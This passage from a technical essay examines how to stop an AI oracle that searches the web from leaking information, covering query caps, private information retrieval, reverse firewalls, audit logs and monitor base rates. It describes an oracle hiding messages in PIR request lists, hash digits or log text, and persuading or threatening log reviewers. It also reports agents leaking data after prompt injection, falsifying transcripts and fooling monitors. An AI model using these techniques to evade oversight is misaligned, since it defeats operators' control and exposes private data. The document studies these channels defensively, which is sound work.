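Many copies of an oracle can together send too much data even if each one stays within a limit that looks strict. The 1985 criteria didn't require engineers to add up the rates of channels that run in parallel, though Gligor recommends considering it. A thousand copies sending 0.1 bits per second each can together send 100 bits per second, which is where the "high" range begins in the old guideline.

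Running an oracle for a long time has the same effect. An oracle that leaks 139 bits per question and answers ten questions a day can send about 63,000 characters in a year, roughly the length of a long report. A thousand copies can send about 63 million characters.

The operator also has to decide what the cap applies to. In a run described in *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system started 10,147 subagents to work on 1,266 BrowseComp questions, about eight per question. Its search logs contain 17,125 different queries, fewer than two per subagent. A cap of 20 queries per subagent would hardly ever have stopped a subagent, yet it would have allowed about 160 queries per question. A cap on total queries per question is much harder to get around.

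### When a cap protects without doing harm

Let h be the number of queries that honest research needs and S the size of the secret in bits. A cap of n queries keeps the whole secret from getting out, at no cost to the research, if

h ≤ n < S / b.

With 20 shuffled form queries, b is about 7, so the cap protects secrets larger than 139 bits. A 256-bit key is too long to leak in full during one question, but two questions would be enough. The operator would have to change the key between questions or count every query sent during the key's lifetime. Gligor's 64-bit key could leak in full during one question. No cap above zero would protect the takeover target, which is only 2 bits.

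The number of queries that honest research needs varies a lot. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gave an agent a budget of between 10 and 50 calls per question to search a structured database. On the larger of its two question sets (258 questions), accuracy was 63.6% with 10 calls, and the agent ran out of calls on 118 questions before it was ready to answer. With 30 calls, it ran out on only 11, and a larger budget brought no measurable gain. The agent averaged about 13 turns when its budget was large enough, so a cap at the average would have cut off many of the harder questions.

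Allowing more web searches doesn't always improve accuracy. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test with Korean questions, raising the limit from 10 searches to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1 point and raised another's by 4. Most models searched more on the questions they got wrong, so many of their extra searches were probably wasted. *DeepStress* found that several systems stopped improving after a few calls, while models set to reason at length kept improving. A cap therefore has to suit the model as well as the question, and a tight cap may hurt the most capable oracles most.

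Telling the oracle about the cap can recover some of the loss. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that, at every budget tested, an agent designed to account for its remaining budget was more accurate than one that took a majority vote over several independent attempts.

Reusing saved answers also lets an oracle answer more questions under a search cap. When Kang and Li let their system reuse answers across 1,000 MuSiQue questions, it answered 23.1% of its sub-questions without a new search, and accuracy didn't fall. But the oracle writes those answers itself, so one run could use them to leave messages for the next. An operator who wants to save searches this way should store only the search results and have each run read them afresh.

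## Private information retrieval

A search provider can still read a query after a proxy has paraphrased, redacted or delayed it. Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a server answer a request without the server's owner learning what the client asked for. *Private Information Retrieval* (Chor, Goldreich and colleagues, 1995) introduced the problem with the example of an investor who wants to look up one share price without revealing which one. The company that plans to buy one of four rivals is in much the same position.

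Formally, the database holds n records in a fixed order, and the client wants record number i. A request is private if the server has the same chance of receiving any particular message q, whichever record the client wants:

Pr(q | i) = Pr(q | j) for all records i and j.

The message then carries 0 bits about the client's choice. A client can always achieve this by downloading the whole database and looking up the record locally. Chor and colleagues proved that no private method needs less traffic than this when there is only one server and its computing power is unlimited. With two servers that hold the same database, there are private methods that need much less traffic.

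### Eight records on two servers

Suppose servers A and B each hold the pension debts of eight companies, in billions of dollars, and the client wants the figure for company 6. The scheme combines numbers using exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Any number combined with itself gives 0, so a number that appears twice cancels out.

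1. The client tosses a coin for each company and lists the ones that come up heads, say 2, 3 and 7. It sends this list to server A.
2. It changes the list only for company 6, adding it if it is missing and removing it if it is there. It sends the new list (2, 3, 6 and 7) to server B.
3. Each server combines the debts on its list by XOR and returns the result.
4. The client combines the two replies. Companies 2, 3 and 7 cancel out, which leaves the debt of company 6.

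| Company | Debt | In binary | On A's list | On B's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0110 | | |
| 2 | 10 | 1010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0001 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 13 | 1101 | | |
| 5 | 2 | 0010 | | |
| 6 | 9 | 1001 | | Yes |
| 7 | 14 | 1110 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 7 | 0111 | | |
| Reply | | | 0101 | 1100 |

Combining 0101 and 1100 gives 1001, which is 9.

Server A learns nothing because its list comes entirely from coin tosses. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible lists, all equally likely. Server B's list depends on the client's choice, but B can't tell what that choice was. Its list could have come from tosses that selected 2, 3 and 7 for a client who wanted company 6, 3, 6 and 7 for one who wanted company 2, or 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 for one who wanted company 1. Each of the eight companies has exactly one set of tosses that leads to B's list, so all eight remain equally likely.

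If the owners of A and B compare their lists, however, the one difference reveals company 6, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

### Keeping the requests short

Each of these lists has 1 bit per record. For a store of 32 million pages, like the one Qu and colleagues built, the client would have to send 4 megabytes to each server to fetch a single page.

Chor and colleagues shorten the request by arranging the records in a square grid and using four servers. The client picks a random set of rows and a random set of columns. It then makes a second version of each set by adding the wanted record's row or column if it is absent, or removing it if it is present. Each server receives a different pairing of a row set with a column set and combines the records where those rows and columns cross. When the client combines the four answers, only the wanted record remains, because every other record appears in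 an even number of them and cancels out.

For 32 million pages, each request shrinks to about 11,300 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes, and each server returns one page's worth of data. But the client now has to rely on four owners, and any two of them could find the page's row, its column or both by comparing requests.

### One server and encryption

The proof that a single server must send everything assumes that its owner has unlimited computing power. In 1997, Eyal Kushilevitz and Rafail Ostrovsky showed that a single server can send far less if its owner can't solve a certain hard mathematical problem.

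Later single-server systems often use homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For the eight companies, the client sends eight encrypted numbers: a 1 for company 6 and a 0 for each of the others. The encryption adds fresh randomness each time, so nobody without the key can tell an encrypted 1 from an encrypted 0. The server multiplies each debt by its encrypted number and adds the results:

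0×6 + 0×10 + 0×1 + 0×13 + 0×2 + 1×9 + 0×14 + 0×7 = 9.

The server gets this 9 only in encrypted form, and only the client can decrypt it. *Don't forget private retrieval* (Zyskind, South and Pentland, 2023) uses the same multiplication with several servers, each holding a share of the numbers that is meaningless on its own. With encryption, the client doesn't have to trust servers not to combine their shares, but it does have to trust that nobody can break the encryption.

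### Why the server has to read everything

*Reducing the Servers Computation in Private Information Retrieval* (Beimel, Ishai and Malkin, 2000) shows that a single server without preprocessing has to read the whole database for practically every request, because if it skipped company 3 to save time, its owner would know that the client hadn't asked for company 3. Several servers can share the work, but on average they must read at least n records between them. In the two-server example, each list has four companies on average, so the servers read an average of eight records in total.

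This takes a lot of work when the collection is large. If 32 million pages average 10 kilobytes each, a single server has to read 320 gigabytes to deliver one page.

Preprocessing can reduce the work. In the example, each server could divide the companies into two groups of four and store the XOR of every possible selection from each group. The server would then store 32 numbers instead of 8, but could answer any request by reading two of them. Beimel and colleagues also show that a server can save work by processing many requests together.

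Chor and colleagues mention a cruder shortcut, in which the client reveals which part of the database it wants to search and uses PIR only within that part. With 1,024 parts, each request openly reveals up to 10 bits, as many as the oracle's whole answer contains in the running example.

### From record numbers to search

Basic PIR assumes that the client knows the number of the record it wants, but a search tool has to find relevant pages first. Tiptoe (Henzinger, Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Zeldovich, 2023) was an early system for private search at web scale. It ranks pages by comparing their embeddings with the query's. Comparing two embeddings takes only multiplication and addition, so a server can compare an encrypted query with every page and return encrypted scores.

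Tiptoe searched 360 million web pages in 2.7 seconds, using 45 servers. Each query took 145 seconds of processor time across all cores and 56.9 mebibytes of traffic, 74% of it before the user typed anything. An oracle's 20 queries would take about 48 minutes of processor time and 1.1 gibibytes of traffic. The team acknowledged in its slides, *Tiptoe*, that the system's results weren't yet as good as those of ordinary search engines. Tiptoe handled general ideas such as "knee pain" better than exact phrases, a drawback for an oracle that needs one named company's accounts.

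*Scalable Private Search with Wally* (2024) describes a more efficient system that leaks a small amount of information to the server. On a database of 3.2 million entries, it handled 7 to 28 times as many queries per second as Tiptoe, with about a seventh to a thirty-first of the traffic. A mathematical limit called differential privacy keeps the leak small, but the system relies on many people searching at the same time. An oracle could repeat a signal over many queries, and small leaks can add up, so the system suits ordinary users better than oracles.

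### Fetching the documents too

Tiptoe identifies relevant pages for the client but doesn't deliver them. If the client then opens a rival's annual report on the live web, that request reveals the interest the private search was meant to hide.

*PIR-RAG* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) combines the search and the delivery. The server sorts documents into clusters by meaning and publishes the centre of each cluster. The client finds the centre closest to its query, then fetches the entire cluster by sending a list of 0s and a single 1, each encrypted. It decrypts the documents and ranks them itself.

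A query over 5,000 documents took 16.84 seconds. Search quality was 0.799 on NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. A graph-based system that Wang and colleagues built for comparison scored 0.901 and took 12.99 seconds, but it would need further private requests to fetch the documents.

In tests, the download grew to as much as 474 megabytes per query. If 5,000 documents average 20 kilobytes each, the collection is only 100 megabytes, so downloading all of it once would take less traffic than one private query of that size.

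*PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) works at a more useful scale, with 8.8 million short passages. The client first uses PIR to look up its query's words in an index and get a list of candidate passages, then ranks them by meaning on its own machine. The faster version, PILLAR-Bin, searches in one exchange with the server. PILLAR-Tree is more accurate but needs several exchanges to narrow down groups of passages.

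On a simulated internet connection, PILLAR-Bin's fastest setting took 0.098 seconds per query. Given the connection's speed, that setting must have transferred less than about 2.5 megabytes per query. It ranked the correct passage in its top ten results for only 23% of the test queries. A slower setting, which took 0.523 seconds, did so for 37%, and PILLAR-Tree's best settings did so for about 56%. With up to 34 megabytes of traffic per query, PILLAR-Tree gave the best results of the systems compared.

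Hiding the query doesn't necessarily make the results worse. PILLAR-Tree scored about 0.32 on mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/rank over the test queries, where rank is the position of the correct passage. Nguyen and colleagues report about 0.31 for an ordinary embedding search with no privacy.

The speed partly comes from work done in advance. Before the first query, the server sends the client the whole collection, and the client keeps part of what it receives. PILLAR-Tree's most accurate settings need over 4.2 gigabytes of storage on the client's side. At a few hundred characters each, 8.8 million passages come to roughly 3 gigabytes of text, so the client stores more data than the text itself contains. (A local copy would also need a search index.)

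### A message in the random list

All these systems are designed for an honest client and a server that may try to learn what the client retrieves. With an oracle, the client may try to leak information, and PIR can then make the leak far worse.

In the eight-company example, an openly stated request can convey at most 3 bits, because it names one of eight companies. If the oracle makes up the "random" list itself, it can send server A any 8-bit message. It then flips company 6's bit in the list for server B and still receives the correct debt, so nothing appears wrong. If it first scrambles the message with a secret key, the list looks exactly like the result of fair coin tosses.

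The problem grows with the size of the database. For 32 million pages, the choice of page carries about 25 bits, whereas the list can carry 32 million bits, or 4 megabytes. Encrypted requests have the same weakness. In *PIR-RAG*, they were up to 24 kilobytes long, enough to carry about 192,000 bits, compared with 104 bits for a free-text query in the running example. Patterson and Sassaman warned in *Subliminal Channels in the Private Information Retrieval Protocols* that the seemingly random data in PIR requests could carry messages, though they were considering human users recruited by an attacker.

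A trusted client, a separate program that the operator controls, therefore has to form the request. The oracle gives it only a record number or a search query. The client tosses the coins or encrypts the query, sends the requests, combines the replies and returns the result. The oracle must not see the lists or be able to cancel a request after the client has drawn them. Otherwise it could keep cancelling until the first three coin tosses matched the 3 bits it wanted to send, which would take eight tries on average.

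If the client is trusted, the content of the requests reveals nothing about what the oracle is searching for. The information that outsiders could get from the oracle's wording falls from 2,080 bits to 0. The 66 bits from its choice of results also fall to 0 if it fetches the pages privately too. The oracle can use whatever words find the best results, because no outsider sees them. PIR also hides the takeover target, which neither a faithful paraphrase nor a cap on queries could protect.

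### Reverse firewalls

If the oracle's own machine has to form the requests, another program can scramble them on the way out. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2014), in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, studied this remedy for people whose computers may be secretly working against them. An ordinary firewall mainly keeps attackers out, whereas a reverse firewall stops a compromised machine from sending secrets to the outside. It has to meet three conditions:

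- If the machine works properly, the firewall doesn't break the protocol.
- However the machine behaves, the user gets the same security as from a correct version of the protocol.
- However the machine behaves, it can't leak information to the outside world.

The firewall doesn't need any of the user's secrets, and the protocol should still be secure without the firewall if the machine is honest. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz built a reverse firewall for oblivious transfer, a close relative of PIR that also protects the database from the client. They gave a general way to convert any protocol into one that has such a firewall.

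In a simple version for the two-server scheme, the firewall tosses its own coin for each of the eight companies to make a random selection. It then changes both lists by adding each selected company that is absent and removing each one that is present. Suppose it selects companies 1, 3 and 4. The list for server A changes from 2, 3 and 7 to 1, 2, 4 and 7, and the list for server B changes from 2, 3, 6 and 7 to 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. The replies are now 15 and 6, or 1111 and 0110 in binary, and combining them still gives 9. Any message that the oracle put in either list is gone, because each server receives a completely random list.

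This works only if the servers' owners don't share the lists they receive. The firewall changes both lists in the same way, so the differences between them remain. An oracle that doesn't care about getting a correct answer can encode a message in where the lists differ. A trusted client always makes them differ in exactly one place, which limits how much the owners can learn by comparing them.

The table shows the most that one page request can carry in the two-server scheme with 32 million pages, not counting timing.

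| Who forms the request | One server's owner can read | Both owners together can read |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle names the page openly | 25 bits | 25 bits |
| Oracle writes both lists | 32 million bits | 64 million bits |
| Oracle writes both lists, reverse firewall scrambles them | 0 bits | 32 million bits |
| Trusted client writes both lists | 0 bits | 25 bits |

Researchers are still extending the idea. A summary published by the cryptographers' association IACR (2025) describes reverse firewalls for secure messaging, but it covers only machines that keep working normally after someone has corrupted them. An oracle might instead, for example, deliberately send a malformed request, and if the firewall blocks it, outsiders may notice that the request is missing.

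A trusted client is simpler than a reverse firewall and gives better protection if the servers collude, so it is the better choice when the oracle's operator can install one. A reverse firewall makes more sense when the operator can't replace the program that forms the requests.

### What outsiders can still learn

PIR hides which record a request is for but not that someone has sent a request. The timing and number of requests can still carry a message, unless the operator uses the fixed schedule and dummy queries described earlier. Dummies are easier to write with PIR because a server can't distinguish them from real requests.

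The size of a request can also reveal details such as the number of words in the query. Nguyen and colleagues prevent this by looking up the same number of words every time. Their client adds random entries to short queries and cuts extra words from long ones. It also makes a fixed number of exchanges with the server. If the oracle can choose between several databases, its choice remains visible unless the client queries all of them every time.

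Wang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it receives. A server owner who breaks the protocol could corrupt one record and watch whether the client retries. A retry would suggest that the client wanted that record, so the trusted client should never repeat a request outside its schedule.

Schemes with several servers also depend on the servers' owners not colluding. Chor and colleagues thought that the damage to an owner's reputation would be a strong deterrent, as it would be for a bank caught in fraud. But they advise users not to rely on this deterrent if they stand to lose more than the server's owner. Armstrong and O'Rourke feared an arbitrarily capable oracle, and a message from one could do far more harm than the loss of an owner's reputation. This favours single-server encryption.

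### Influence on the world

A PIR request can't edit or delete a page, because the server only uses it to combine stored records. It also can't raise one page's visit count or leave readable text in a public log. This rules out the edits to the German wiki and the queries that appeared in Vanderbilt's visitor statistics. If a trusted client also fixes the timing and number of requests, the oracle's choice of what to look up can't affect the server's later contents, which breaks the feedback loop between the oracle and the world.

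Private retrieval puts a much heavier load on the server than an ordinary search does. If a thousand copies of an oracle each sent 20 queries to a system as demanding as Tiptoe, the queries would take about 800 hours of processor time. Sending queries on a fixed schedule makes the load predictable but doesn't reduce it.

PIR doesn't stop prompt injections in stored pages from reaching the oracle, but those injections can't make the trusted client put private data into a readable request.

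### Why ordinary search engines can't do this

An operator can't put a PIR client in front of a commercial search engine, because the engine needs the query in plaintext. Much of its speed comes from skipping every page that doesn't contain the query's words, which it can't do when those words are hidden from it.

According to lecture notes from MIT, Tiptoe replaces a modern search engine's method with one that encryption can handle. A search company would therefore have to build and run a separate service, and it would probably have little reason to, since it would lose information that it can now store, sell or use to train its models.

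Each live website would also have to run its own PIR server, and outsiders could still see which site the client contacted. In practice, PIR works only with collections whose owners have agreed to support it.

### A local copy instead

An operator that can hold the collection on its own machines doesn't need this cryptography, because the secrecy of a frozen snapshot doesn't depend on encryption or on separate owners staying honest. Zyskind and colleagues observe that ordinary embedding search always leaks information unless the queries and the database both stay local.

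The size of a corpus is seldom a good reason on its own to prefer PIR to a local copy. At 10 kilobytes per page, the 360 million pages that Tiptoe searched would take 3.6 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Searching them locally would take more equipment, but probably less than the 45 servers that Tiptoe used.

PIR is more useful when the owner of a collection will answer requests but won't hand over a copy. For example, a publisher might sell access to a legal or medical database this way. PILLAR wouldn't work in this case because it starts by sending the client everything. The publisher would also have to accept that it can't see which records its customers read.

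Another possible reason is freshness, because the server's owner can update the collection without the oracle's operator having to download it again. This matters most for a large collection that changes throughout the day.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PRAG* that local copies are a poor fit for organisations whose members share a large, changing collection on rented servers. Their system encrypts both the documents and the queries, so the company that rents out the servers can't read either. On 100,000 samples, searches took about 1.3 or 7.9 seconds, depending on the mode, and found 72% to 74% of the results they should have. An operator who keeps private files on someone else's machines might accept those delays and missed results, but an oracle that searches public pages doesn't need to hide the documents. A local copy is usually better for such an oracle, and it also lets the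 operator keep a readable record of every search without relying on a trusted client to make one.

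## Query logs and audits

Forms, fixed schedules and private retrieval limit what an oracle can send, and none of them requires anyone to judge individual queries. Audited retrieval depends on that judgement. The operator records every query, page request and result somewhere the system can't reach, and people or programs review the record before a query goes out, during the run or after it ends.

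*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, suggests a log entry that links each tool call to its session, the agent's plan and the permission it used. For a search tool, the entry should also include the query as the oracle wrote it, the version the proxy sent and the results. If the proxy kept only its own paraphrase, nobody could look for hidden messages in the original.

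### What each timing can stop

Reviewing queries before they are sent is the only way to prevent a leak, but it delays every query and blocks some legitimate ones. If a reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate queries, about 18% of sessions with 20 legitimate queries will have at least one refused. A refusal can also leave a gap that outsiders notice, so the proxy should send a dummy query in its place.

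People seem to be poor at this kind of review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected commands from a coding agent. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the product that includes this check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But a hidden message in a search query would be harder to spot than a destructive command.

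Review during the run avoids most of the delay, but the system keeps acting while the reviewer works. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, warns that serious misbehaviour can become an unrecoverable failure before the inspection finishes. If the oracle in the running example sends one query a minute and each review takes five minutes, a bad query and up to five more get out, which together can carry about 680 bits. The operator could pause the run during each review, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if everything stops, one unclear case can hold up unrelated, low-risk work.

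Human review often takes longer than five minutes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes AI labs monitoring their own coding agents with a delay of about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. By then the oracle would have sent all 20 queries.

A review after the run can detect a message but can't take it back. The operator can still change a leaked password, warn a website's owner or fix the fault before the next run, but can't undo the leak if a rival has learned that it is a takeover target. Detection can also come very late. A human moderator noticed the agents on the German wiki about three weeks before visitors linked to OpenAI appeared, and TNW reports that no automated system caught them.

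Later review may also deter leaks, but only if the result affects something the system is trying to get. An operator could withhold reward when an audit finds a suspicious query. That wouldn't deter the oracle Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed, because no later penalty could outweigh its reward for escaping. As with privacy training, penalties may teach a system to hide its messages better.

### Checking the answer instead of the requests

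*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that the software developers it studied rarely watched their agents work. Many gave their agents small tasks and relied on reviewing the output.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a check would miss. They asked an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to summarise a web page. The page contained an injected instruction to send private data to another server, which recorded the requests it received. Across 480 runs, they varied where the instruction was on the page, whether the agent reached the page through a redirect, and whether the data was sent whole or in pieces.

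The agent leaked data in 423 of 480 attack runs (88.1%). In 95% of those 423 runs, its final answer looked harmless, so a check on the answer would have missed the leak. In 120 further runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

Splitting the data across requests made each request look less suspicious. The first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of the runs that sent the data whole, but in only 26.3% of the runs that split it. The share of runs in which data leaked fell much less, from about 99% to 77%. An operator who measured only individual requests would therefore greatly overestimate how much splitting reduced the leak.

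In a separate set of 270 runs, network controls prevented leaks better than instructions to the model. Without any defence, data leaked in every run. A warning in the prompt reduced leaks to 67% of runs, marking web content as untrusted had no effect, and the two together reduced leaks to 57%. A rule that allowed requests only to listed sites stopped every leak.

Two filters that looked for secret-like text in the requests also let nothing through, but the agent tried to send data in only 23% of runs with one filter and never with the other. It isn't clear why a filter outside the model would change what the agent attempts, so these results are weak evidence of how well the filters work.

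The tests helped the attacker by putting the private data in plain view of the model, but they also helped the defender, because the attacker's site was clearly not on the list of allowed sites and the attacks didn't adapt to the defences. Such a list would also help an oracle less than it helped this agent, because an oracle's list has to include the search provider.

### Finding ten bad queries in a million

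Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when bad queries are rare. Suppose a service handles a million queries a day, of which 10 are bad, and its reviewer catches 90% of the bad queries and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day, the reviewer flags 9 bad queries and about 10,000 harmless ones.

In symbols, if p is the share of queries that are bad, d the share of bad queries that the reviewer catches and f the share of harmless queries that it wrongly flags, the share of flagged queries that are really bad is

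pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Here that is about 0.09%, or one in 1,112. Checking every flagged query at two minutes each would take about 334 hours a day, the work of about 42 people. By comparison, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes monitoring at AI labs in which tens of cases a week reach human reviewers.

Lowering the false alarm rate matters much more than catching every bad query, which would only raise the number caught from 9 to 10. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer break-ins. In his example, a small office produces a million log records a day, and two break-ins affect ten records each. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, even a detector that misses nothing can wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 2% of alarms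 are real, and Axelsson expects the security officer to stop paying attention to them.

Current checks fall well short of that. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic's check on coding agents wrongly flagged 0.4% of real actions and missed 17% of overeager ones in an earlier test. If it had the same error rates on search queries, about 8 of the roughly 4,000 queries it flagged would be bad.

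A second reviewer can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it had the same error rates and checked only the 10,009 flagged queries, it would flag about 8 bad ones and 100 harmless ones, which people could read in an afternoon. But two language models will probably misjudge many of the same queries, so the real gain would be smaller.

These calculations also assume that the reviewer can recognise a bad query. If a hidden message looks exactly like an ordinary search, the reviewer flags it no more often than any other query. With a 1% flag rate, the reviewer would find one of these messages about every ten days, by chance.

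The operator needs to measure the reviewer's catch rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends checking a sample of the cases that nobody flagged. That works for common faults, but here only one bad query remains among some 990,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of including it. Planting known bad queries is more practical. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested the monitor it uses during training on known forms of cheating, and that the monitor reliably detected about 90% of them. Such a test can't show how many unfamiliar messages a reviewer would miss.

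### Reviewing whole sessions

Reviewing queries one at a time misses the mosaic effect and secrets that a system sends in pieces. Controls on agents that analyse databases have the same weakness, according to *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026). They check each tool call but don't track how much a session has disclosed in total. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, lists leakage that builds up over a session among the risks that existing work covers least.

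A program can look for patterns across a session. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests measuring how similar a user's prompts are, because a long series of nearly identical ones may be an attempt to extract a document piece by piece. It also suggests watching for usage that stays just below a limit. The similarity test would produce false alarms on an oracle's queries, since honest agents also reword failed searches.

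Reviewing sessions instead of single queries doesn't necessarily reduce the amount people have to read. A million queries make 50,000 sessions of 20. If each of the 10 bad queries is in a different session and the error rates stay the same, the reviewer flags 9 bad sessions and about 500 harmless ones. Together, the flagged sessions contain about 10,180 queries, slightly more than the 10,009 that a reviewer of single queries would flag. Session review does let people see each query in context.

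It also does not remove the problem of rare events. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested programs that check records of finished sessions for signs that an attacker had taken over the agent. One detector scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well it ranks hijacked sessions above normal ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When 2% of sessions were hijacked, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In our example, 0.02% of sessions are bad, so the same detector would raise about 1,245 false alerts for every true one.

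Detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one collection of sessions did no better than chance on another. A general monitor, which asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, did much better on the second collection. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its model, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of normal ones. At the example's rate of 0.02%, only about one alert in 216 would be real. These figures are for hijacked agents, which often do something visibly unrelated to the user's request. An oracle that hides messages in relevant searches would probably be harder to catch.

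### The log as a channel to its readers

The people who review the log read text that the oracle wrote. In the running example, the oracle may give people only a 10-bit answer, but its log can carry all 2,265 bits, more than any single outsider could receive. This objection is especially serious with a frozen snapshot, because a log that people read is then by far the largest channel left.

The people who read the logs may also be a riskier audience than a search company, because they work for the operator and may be able to change the oracle's restrictions. An oracle could write queries meant to persuade them, threaten them or win their sympathy. If they read only flagged queries, it could make its messages suspicious on purpose to get them read.

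The operator can limit how much of the log reaches people. The table shows the ceilings for the running example, not counting the answer.

| What people read | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Whole log | 2,265 bits |
| One of the 20 entries, chosen at random | 113 bits |
| A yes-or-no verdict on each query | 20 bits |
| A form with 32 topics and 4 risk grades | 7 bits |
| One yes-or-no verdict on the session | 1 bit |

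With machine review, a program reads the log and gives people only a verdict. Such programs are easy to fool. Charnock and colleagues describe a trial by the evaluation group METR in which basic attacks reliably deceived Anthropic's monitors, even after a warning about the attack. An oracle could write an attack like this into a query. If it controlled the reviewer completely, the operator could no longer detect bad queries, but one verdict would still carry only 1 bit to people.

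For that limit to hold, people must respond to a bad verdict without opening the log, for instance by discarding the answer and ending the run. They then can't find out whether the alarm was false. Alarms could be more accurate if the reviewing program read the oracle's reasoning as well as its queries. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR result in which access to reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. Only the program should see that reasoning, since showing it to people would expose them to even more of the oracle's text.

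Sampling gives people less to read but offers weaker protection. If they read one entry in 20, the oracle can ensure that someone sees a short message by putting it in every query. Reading one session in 100 makes any particular message unlikely to get through, but if a thousand copies of the oracle each run a session, people would still read about ten of them.

A fixed-size summary can carry only a limited number of bits, as long as the program that writes it must choose from set values. The designers have to count those bits together with the answer's, so the 7-bit form and the 10-bit answer add up to 17 bits. If the safe limit is 10 bits, the form leaves 3 for the answer, or eight possible answers. A free-text summary has no comparable limit, because the program writing it might copy a persuasive message from the log.

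People could also wait to read the log until the episode has ended and the system has received its reward. An oracle that cares only about that reward then has nothing to gain by influencing the people who read the log. A counterfactual oracle already needs this delay during erasure episodes. Waiting doesn't reduce the number of bits, and it gives no protection if the oracle has aims beyond its reward. It also prevents people from stopping a query, though a program still can.

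### Protecting the log from the system

A log of an oracle's queries is of little use if the oracle can edit it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the Hugging Face incident. The proxy should therefore write the log from the requests that pass through it, and the oracle should have no access to the proxy except to send those requests.

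Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. Charnock and colleagues report that, in the same incident, machine resets and runs that ended early left about 10% of agent activity out of the transcripts. They also report that Anthropic's monitoring had missed all calls by subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts. Such gaps are less likely if every route to the outside passes through one proxy.

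*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several ways to protect a log from later changes. Append-only storage accepts new records but doesn't allow anyone to alter old ones. A hash chain makes changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and each new hash covers both the latest record and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ).

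If someone alters record 5, its hash and every later hash no longer match. An intruder who controls the storage could recalculate the whole chain, so the operator should regularly send the latest hash to a separate place, such as a public register.

Publishing a hash creates a small channel, because an oracle that can predict the hash could try different queries until the last few digits encoded a message. Sending 10 bits this way would take about 1,024 attempts, which a program could make in a fraction of a second. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before calculating the hash, and by publishing at fixed times.

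An attacker may take over the machine that writes the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on logs for AI agents, cites a 1997 report by Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee on forward integrity, which addresses this. The machine signs each record with a secret key, calculates a new key from the old one and destroys the old one. An attacker who breaks in on Friday can forge records from then on, but can't convincingly rewrite Thursday's. None of these methods can show that a record was true when the machine wrote it.

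### What the log reveals to a thief

A complete log puts in one place the secrets that the other measures are meant to keep apart. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that it may contain the full task, the system's reasoning and personal data from the results, which makes it valuable to attackers. The company planning a takeover could use a frozen snapshot or private retrieval to hide its target from every outsider, and the name would still get out if someone stole the log.

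The operator can reduce this risk by encrypting the sensitive fields, limiting who may read them and for what purpose, and deleting old records. If the hash chain covers the encrypted records, the operator can delete an old record's text without altering the log. Destroying the record's key makes the text unreadable, and the encrypted version stays in place so that the chain still matches.

Deciding how long to keep the key is harder. Next year, an auditor with a better detector might find a message that today's reviewer missed, but only if the text is still readable. Keeping the key longer would also help a thief. A single retention period would not suit the whole log, because a takeover target's name loses most of its value once the purchase is public, while a person's medical details may stay sensitive for life.

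## Does an oracle with a restricted search tool remain an oracle?

An oracle that searches the live web affects the world before it answers, so by the strict definition it isn't an oracle. Someone who wants to keep both the name and the search tool can argue as follows:

1. An oracle is safe to the extent that its answer is its only effect on the world.
2. Live queries and page requests are further effects.
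3. Restrictions on the search tool remove those further effects.
4. So an oracle with a restricted search tool is as safe as one that never searched.

Hardly anyone disputes that queries have effects, but people have disagreed about the rest of the question since 2021, when OpenAI gave a language model a web browser.

### WebGPT and its links

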